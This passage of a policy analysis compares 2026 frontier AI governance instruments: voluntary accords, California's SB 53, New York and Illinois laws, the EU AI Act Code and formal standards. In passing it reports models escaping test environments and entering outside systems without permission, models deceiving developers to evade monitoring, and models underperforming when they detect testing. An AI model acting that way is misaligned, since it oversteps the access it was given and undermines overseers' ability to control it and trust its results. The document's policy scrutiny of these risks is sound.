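The signatories listed dangers to monitor, but the reported terms include no thresholds. They don't set a level of ability at which a company must act, an acceptable level of risk or a common test.

An auditor can still find out whether a company's controls work as the company intended. But the imaginary company and its rival would both pass if they followed their own rules, even though the first acts when the success rate doubles and the second waits until it is five times as high. Financial auditors, in contrast, check accounts against rules that apply to every company.

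Under one term, which comes close to a common limit, the companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The term followed incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures.

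The rule is clearer than a promise to prevent "significant" uplift, because an auditor can look for unauthorised access in a company's records. But it only covers what a model does against its developer's wishes. Most of the companies' cyber thresholds are about how much a model may help a human criminal, which the rule doesn't limit.

### The case for the accord and the case against it

The accord's supporters include people who would normally be wary of AI regulation. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he thought the accord aimed to balance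 regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei called it a start.

If the companies keep to it, the accord will bring some real changes. Anthropic's own policy requires outside review only for certain risk reports, whereas the accord, as reported, calls for an outside auditor without that condition. The accord also covers Nvidia and xAI, which were not among the Forum's six members in 2025. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord only the week before it was signed, at a state dinner.

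A less flattering explanation for that speed is that the companies were promising little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already did some of these things or had previously committed to them. One of the companies also helped write the terms. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft himself. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

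Other critics object to self-policing itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith" in it after the hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Outside audits could still be useful under either criticism, since both concern what happens when an audit finds something that would be expensive to fix.

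The signatories and the White House also disagree about what the accord is for. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei described it as only a start, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the job as done. The accord gives companies practice at being audited before a law requires it if Amodei is right, but takes the place of that law if Sacks is.

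### Promises made in Paris and advice from London

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

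The Paris Call is weaker than the American accord on testing, because a company can decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for a particular model. It is stronger on incidents, because its signatories agreed to warn each other, while the accord's four layers send information up to a company's own board. The American task force has since moved in that direction. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies in October to report incidents.

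Of the Forum's six members, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the Washington document, and Microsoft signed only the Paris one. Companies can choose which set of promises to sign, or sign none.

The British government has so far offered advice. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set out a plan to develop technical best practice, and said it did not want to mandate requirements. The institute tests models itself and, unlike an industry body, doesn't need the consent of member companies, so it can more easily recommend practices that no company has yet adopted. Companies can ignore the expensive parts of its advice, but they could no longer claim that no better practice was known.

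### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

The commitments AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 have had the longest time to show results. Seven companies made the eight commitments at first, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to have both their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers, and to protect the weights of unreleased models.

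The promises should still apply. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to models more powerful than the best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all of today's leading models meet that condition. The companies also intended to keep their promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and Congress has not passed a law that does so.

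Academic researchers later scored all sixteen companies, using a detailed marking scheme they wrote for each of the eight commitments and public information about each company's practices. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. At least one company got full marks on six of the commitments, so those promises were possible to keep, but on five of them at least one company got nothing.

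Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged only about 54 per cent.

These scores measure what a company discloses as well as what it does. A company might guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it, since details could help a thief. Meta and Stability AI, which both scored zero, had also publicly released the weights of many of their models and so had less to protect. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives the public little reassurance, even if the company is keeping it.

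The Forum's six members had the six highest totals, each at least 60 per cent, but this does not show that membership makes companies keep their word. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign, and they are among the largest developers of frontier models, with more safety staff and more journalists watching them than the others. Any of these differences could explain the result. Companies that already took safety seriously may also have been keener to join.

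In the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company promised to publish a framework by the February 2025 summit, which is much easier to check. According to counts by METR and by Williams and colleagues, only twelve or thirteen companies had one in late 2025, so at least seven of the twenty signatories were eight months or more past the deadline.

A company could meet the deadline for publishing a safety framework with a document that committed it to very little. It can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

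### When a voluntary standard holds

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if it expects breaking it to cost more. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, and the company would lose $50 million in business if people found out it had skipped it. Skipping the safeguard saves money on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. Some executives would keep the promise anyway, but a standard that has to work for the whole industry can't rely on that.

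This fits the 2023 scores, in which companies showed the least evidence of protecting weights, work that is expensive and out of public view. By the same reasoning, the signatories of the White House accord will probably hire their auditors on time, because journalists will ask for names in January. Outsiders will find it much harder to discover whether an auditor gets to see the most worrying test results. None of the accord's reported terms requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

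Vague wording also makes discovery less likely. Nobody can show that a company has ignored "significant" uplift if the company decides what is significant.

The size of the penalty depends on who finds out and what they can do about it:

- **The public** is worried but poorly informed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is a judgement on the whole industry. A careful company gains little from its promises if people can't tell it apart from a careless one.
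- **Business customers** can do more than ordinary users, because a bank or hospital can write an audit into its contract and take its money elsewhere if the company refuses.
- **Insurers** could charge less to companies that pass an audit, but only if they can estimate how much an audit lowers the risk. That is difficult for catastrophes that have never happened.
- **Courts** may matter more as incidents accumulate. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over a case in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A plaintiff could use a company's published promises as evidence of what reasonable care would have involved. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

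Companies may also keep to voluntary standards in the hope of avoiding a law. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards legislation. In 2026 the threat of federal legislation is weaker. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

American nuclear plant operators regulate themselves, with strong backing from their insurer and a government regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because another accident at any one plant could have ruined them all. The institute inspects and rates each plant, and the operators' insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums. If self-regulation fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

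AI companies have a similar shared interest, because the hacking incidents at a few of them put the whole industry under pressure. But they have no inspectorate of their own, and no regulator can shut them down for breaking a voluntary standard.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules under government supervision and can fine or expel its members. An AI body with such powers would need much more precise rules than the companies have agreed on so far, because it would struggle to justify a fine that depended on the meaning of "significant".

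## What laws and formal standards require, and what they leave to the companies

A company can abandon a voluntary standard, but some of the promises in its safety framework are now legally binding. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. The European Union's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also publish voluntary guidance on managing risk.

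| Instrument | Must a company have a framework? | Who sets the thresholds? | Who checks? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Yes, if it is a large developer | The company | The Attorney General, with reports from the state's emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, if it is a large developer | The company | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
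| Illinois (framework and audits from January 2028) | Yes, if it is a large developer | The company | An independent auditor every year, the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (fines possible since August 2026) | Yes, if it signed the Code; otherwise it must show another adequate way to comply | The company, which must justify them | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
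| ISO standards | Only if it adopts the standard | The company | An auditor, if the company hires one | None |
| NIST guidance | No | The company | Nobody | None |

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models must publish basic facts about them, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. They don't need a framework, and the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

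A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
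6. updating the framework;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to serious incidents;
9. governing all of this internally;
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

Three of the twelve frameworks METR surveyed in December 2025 had no capability thresholds. A company that the law covers would have to add some, but the law doesn't limit how high they can be, and no official has to approve them.

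The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

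The framework a company publishes to comply with the law may be a different document from its better-known policy. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, for which the company's Responsible Scaling Policy now has no threshold.

### Which dangers the law covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

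The definition provides only half of a risk threshold, because it specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no probability above which the risk is too high. Two companies could both accept the definition while one tolerates a 1 in 100 yearly chance of such harm and the other tolerates only 1 in a million.

The definition also leaves a gap for cyberattacks. If a criminal directs a model through an attack on a hospital, a human is supervising it, so the attack doesn't clearly count, however much the model helped. Yet most of the companies' own cyber thresholds are about this kind of help.

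The law is stricter than several company frameworks on one point. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if the source is not an AI model. A company therefore can't argue that a danger falls outside the law because a rival's chatbot already gives the same instructions.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

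- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

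The theft of the weights of the world's best model would not trigger a report under the first of these until somebody was hurt. Most break-ins by a model would not trigger one either, if they injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage. This limitation soon mattered. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

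Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 too, at the expense of provisions on safety and liability.

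### How a lax framework can comply when a strict one does not

SB 53 makes a company liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company can now be fined for breaking a promise that it could once have broken without legal consequences. But how much the law requires of a company here depends on what it promised.

The imaginary company's framework requires new safeguards when a model makes volunteers twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory exercise, while its rival's framework sets the threshold at five times. Suppose each company has a model that makes success 2.5 times as likely and releases it without new safeguards.

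The first company has broken the law and may have to pay up to $1 million. The rival has complied, although its model is just as dangerous.

Suppose the new safeguards would cost $10 million. The first company can install them, it can ignore its framework and risk a fine of $1 million, or it can raise its threshold to three times and publish a justification before the release, which costs almost nothing. The law sets no standard for the justification.

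A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little and to use words such as "significant" rather than numbers that the Attorney General could check.

The law does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. Staff, journalists and customers can read the justification, and the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. A large developer must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response. Outsiders would rarely learn that a company had skipped a step in its own framework, so these employees are probably the best source of information about violations.

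The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large", and 0.002 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. A company could commit several violations at once, but the law has no rule for counting them.

### How New York and Illinois differ

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026. The version that legislators passed in 2025 had banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court decide how much risk was unreasonable. The final version dropped the ban and adopted most of the text of California's law, including the ten subjects and the definition of catastrophic risk.

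The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still tougher than SB 53 in several ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which should make it harder to publish only generalities. They must also report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

New York will also have a dedicated office for this work, inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and share its running costs. This partly solves the shortage of government staff, because the legislature doesn't have to fund experts each year.

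The office can make rules to implement the law and may add reporting requirements. It is doubtful that the office could use this power to set a threshold, because the law refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". A company could argue in court that a rule replacing those thresholds went beyond implementing the law. The office might have more success with a rule requiring companies to explain their thresholds in a common format.

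The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds an annual audit. The auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

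But an Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits confirm compliance with the companies' "own standards". In the example above, a competent auditor would report a deviation at the stricter company and none at its rival. The auditor may recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is too high.

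Illinois's audit requirement also takes effect late. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), registration and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028. Even a company that started an audit on the first day would have its thresholds checked two years after California made them compulsory.

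Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. However, the laws standardise only the subjects a framework covers and the reports that go with it, so a company can comply with all three and still choose any threshold.

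### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

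The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

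Under that chapter, a signatory must have a safety framework and decide in it which risks are acceptable. It has to do this for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company

1. defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached;
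2. explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why this is appropriate;
3. adds a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards;
4. goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and otherwise adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it.

The framework must also disclose whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence over the decision to go ahead, and how.

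So the company still chooses the level, but it must defend its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Signatories give the office their framework and a report on each model. The office can demand more documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or take it off the European market.

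In California, the rival with the fivefold threshold only has to publish it and follow it. In Europe, the AI Office could ask why the rival chose five and conclude that the criterion was not appropriate. But the office has no official number, so it would have to argue each case from the evidence, and the company could challenge a fine in the EU's courts. If the office rejected several thresholds and explained why, its decisions could gradually establish a common minimum standard. If it accepted any threshold that came with a plausible explanation, Europe's system would differ from California's mainly in requiring more paperwork.

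The Code's incident-reporting rules are stricter than the American ones. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Four months is too short to show how the AI Office will use this power or interpret words such as "appropriate".

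### How a formal standard comes about

Laws often leave technical detail to standards bodies, and both SB 53 and the AI Act give these bodies a possible role. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a standard formally recognised by the Commission is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. If a standards body agreed on a threshold, these provisions could give the threshold some legal weight without a new law, although SB 53 would only require a company to explain how it had taken the standard into account.

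ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. The members of the responsible committee first vote on a proposal for a new standard. Experts then write a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it, usually more than once. To pass the main vote, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against it. The process usually takes about three years.

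The national bodies send experts from companies, universities, government and consumer groups. Employers generally pay for their experts' time, which favours large companies over charities and small firms. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, these committees include people who don't work for AI developers, but both groups tend to settle on what most participants can already accept.

In 2023, the joint AI committee of two standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published a guide to managing AI risks (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for how an organisation should run its AI work (ISO/IEC 42001). Neither contains a capability threshold for frontier models.

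Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, also have a joint AI committee that writes standards to support the AI Act. The Commission's 2023 request covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. The request did not cover general-purpose models, which is one reason the Code of Practice matters so much.

NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate companies. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two years after Congress ordered it, and added guidance on generative AI in 2024. Companies use both voluntarily. The framework explicitly lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

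The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is the federal government's AI testing centre. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its job is to test models under voluntary agreements with companies and to help develop voluntary standards, so it could test a proposed threshold on real models before recommending it, which an ordinary standards committee can't do. A bad test result doesn't in itself stop a company from releasing a model.

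### What the standards and the company frameworks could learn from each other

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. Most of the standards were general, but it also used one for medical devices.

Under the standards, an organisation first describes what a product is for and where people will use it, then decides how to measure likelihood and harm, and only then assesses the risks. The companies usually begin with a fixed list of dangers and a threshold for each. They seldom explain why they chose a particular threshold or how a test result translates into a likelihood of harm. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether different companies' tiers, or even the tiers within one framework, represented the same level of risk. Anthropic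 was among the most open about its reasoning at the time, and it offered an analogy with the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, on which it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels.

The standards are also stricter about comparisons. A maker of medical devices may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the two could affect the risk. Some AI companies use results from comparable models to decide what to test, but it was unclear whether they had examined the differences in this way. The same kind of examination would be useful for marginal-risk clauses, which depend on claims that a rival's model is equally dangerous.

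The companies do some things better than the general standards. Several run quick tests for early signs of a dangerous ability and follow them up with thorough ones, a sequence that general standards rarely describe. Many of their frameworks also provide for testing by outsiders, and some for reporting incidents, which the general AI risk standards don't explicitly cover. The standards' first step is to describe what a product is for, which is hard to do for a model that can both draft contracts and debug a power station's software.

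Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. They say future standards should require companies to justify their thresholds, refer to established limits in other fields where these exist, and tie each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm. An outsider could then compare the imaginary company's twofold threshold with its rival's fivefold one and see how much more risk the rival was accepting. Each company would still choose how much risk to accept, because risk management standards typically describe only how an organisation should choose its criteria and apply them consistently.

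Formal standards are also slow to develop and revise. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC's reviews can be anywhere from 3 to 12 years apart. Work on a standard published at the end of 2026 would typically have begun three years earlier, when GPT-4 was among the best models in the world. If the first draft had named a hacking test, models would probably have mastered it before the final vote. The process is better suited to the parts of a threshold that change slowly, such as how certain a company must be that its model is below the threshold, or what it must disclose about its tests.

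### Gathering evidence before fixing limits

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a different approach. They recommended one they called "trust but verify", and Senator Scott Wiener announced in July 2025 that SB 53 would build on it (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long defence of the approach, *Trust but Verify*, by a group that Scott Singer led and that included Marta Ziosi, on 10 November 2026. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own precautions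 but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings to write better laws.

Anthropic found parts of its first policy unhelpful within about a year, which supports the worry about acting too early. Requiring companies to publish their promises and keep them also made the law easier for New York and Illinois to copy. A dispute over the right threshold might have held up all three states.

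The group considers SB 53 insufficient. It wants California to strengthen independent testing, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. After finishing work on the report, one author joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another joined Anthropic.

A critic could accept the whole argument and still object that it lets the companies set the limit. Verification checks whether a company did what it said it would do. The imaginary company's rival would pass every such check with a threshold that most of the public might find intolerable if they understood it.

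Under the present laws, the company chooses how much risk to accept. More evidence can improve estimates of the risk, but it wouldn't settle how much is acceptable.

There may also be less evidence than the argument assumes. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test models. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the office's annual incident reports will be anonymized. The law defines incidents so narrowly that the first report, due in 2027, could omit most of what went wrong in 2026.

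Defenders of the approach can reply that these are faults in one law, which California can correct by widening the definition and giving officials more access. They can also point out that a public limit is of little use until somebody can check whether a company is within it. That is a good reason to build the capacity for checking first, but not to delay choosing a limit. American nuclear regulators took more than six years to agree on their safety goals. A government that started consulting on an AI limit now could gather evidence in the meantime, and would have the limit ready by the time it could check companies against it.

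A smaller step would be to require each company to state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. The company would still set its own limit, but the public would know what it was. None of the three state laws requires this, and SB 53 sets no deadline for legislators to decide whether they have enough evidence to go further.

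## Proposals for thresholds set by public bodies

Current laws let each company choose its own thresholds. Between September and December 2026, an unsigned American policy paper, a coalition of campaign groups, Microsoft and a committee of British MPs all proposed giving governments a larger role in setting them.

### Hazard levels for AI models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the American paper, has the most specific plan of the four. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice.

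Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards match a model's level. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

The plan is weakest on the consequences of a breach. Its penalties apply to defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. It includes no penalty for a company that sells the public a model with inadequate safeguards, and it doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop such a model's release. The paper also lists no author, so it is hard to judge how much political support the plan has.

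### The scales it copies

The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far harm from an accident could spread. An accident at a Category 1 facility, such as a large reactor, could seriously affect people beyond the site. At a Category 2 facility the serious effects would stay on the site, and at a Category 3 facility they would stay close to the accident. For most buildings, the operator adds up the radioactive material inside and compares the total with a published table. About 39 grams of plutonium-239 is enough for Category 3. The operator must then write a safety analysis and get the department to approve it.

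American health agencies describe four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a sink and safe working habits. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires controlled entry and air that flows inwards. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and requires staff to work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply.

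The manual that describes biosafety levels is advisory, although funding conditions and separate laws on the most dangerous germs make much of it binding in practice. Laboratories also assess the risks of their own work when they choose a level, which makes the system more like AI companies' current arrangements than the paper implies.

### Where the likeness to AI breaks down

Both scales start from something an inspector can establish before work begins, such as the amount of plutonium or the species of germ. Nobody can establish a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards the result depends on how it is tested. A model that fails a hacking exercise with little computing power may complete it with more. It may also score below its ability because it detects that it is being tested.

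Containment is also different, because a Level 4 laboratory keeps its viruses away from the public, whereas an AI company usually wants as many people as possible to use its model. The company's safeguards therefore have to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Protecting the weights is closer to ordinary containment, but a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. A company also can't recall weights it has let people download.

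The hazards also change at different speeds. Tuberculosis is about as dangerous as it was ten years ago, but a test can become too easy for AI models within months. Even the nuclear table needs occasional revision. The Department of Energy used to set the plutonium limit for Category 3 at 8.4 grams, and raised it after updating its estimates of the radiation dose people would receive. Agencies would have to revise an AI scale far more often.

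A more basic difficulty is that the nuclear categories measure how bad an accident could be if the safeguards failed, but not how likely it is. A hazard level therefore does not set a limit on risk. A similar scale for AI would put the imaginary company's model at a high level, because it could help novices kill a thousand people. The agencies would still have to decide how good the safeguards at that level must be.

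Without safeguards, that model would add about 1 in 2,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If the agencies required safeguards that stop 90 per cent of attackers, the added risk would fall to 1 in 20,000, and at 99 per cent it would fall to 1 in 200,000. In choosing a level, the agencies would be deciding how much risk the public has to accept, even if their rules stated no probability. They could make this clear by publishing the risk estimate behind each level.

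The resident examiners are easier to copy from existing regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and rotates them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wanted AI supervisors who work much like those at central banks, for similar reasons.

### A coalition's minimum demand

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, which was negotiating an AI bill. The organisations asked that any law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that would leave states free to go further.

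The signatories include Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, signed as an individual. The signatories cited the summer's incidents, in which models had escaped human oversight, and argued that voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow".

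The letter names no agency, deadline or penalty. That is reasonable in a short letter about a bill that others were still writing, and it probably helped such different groups to agree. But a law could fully meet the groups' demand and still lead to a lenient limit, for instance if the agency in charge adopted the companies' current thresholds.

### Microsoft's call for compulsory testing

Microsoft supports compulsory rules, although it has its own safety framework and helped found the Frontier Model Forum. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Companies would also test their own models, as would qualified third parties, and outside scrutiny would increase with the risk.

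Microsoft wants governments to set safety standards that build on practices the industry has already developed, while "retaining authority over requirements, oversight, and consequential decisions". Using those practices would save time, but the public standards could also end up reflecting the industry's tolerance for risk.

The proposal gives more detail than the others on what should happen after a worrying result. Legislation would give governments powers in advance. Governments would start by demanding more information, tests, safeguards or monitoring, or by attaching conditions to a release. If that wasn't enough, they could restrict a developer's access to computing power or take stronger public control.

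Microsoft proposes limits on automated AI research that tighten as the AI works more independently. The strictest limits would not apply to research that people direct with AI's help. Microsoft also wants an evidence-based discussion about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities.

A company can be required to have its model tested without being required to meet a standard. Suppose government testers repeat the imaginary company's laboratory exercise and confirm that the model makes volunteers 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Microsoft's plan would guarantee that the government knew this before the release, but whether the release could go ahead would depend on a standard the government had yet to write.

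### The British committee's first gap

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that they do not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee, whose members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Researchers and companies would inform those decisions.

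This is the closest of the four proposals to the principled case for public limits, because it treats the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. Several of the other gaps concern what a government would need in order to enforce that choice:

- a legal right of access to models;
- independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- evidence of safety before release;
- powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

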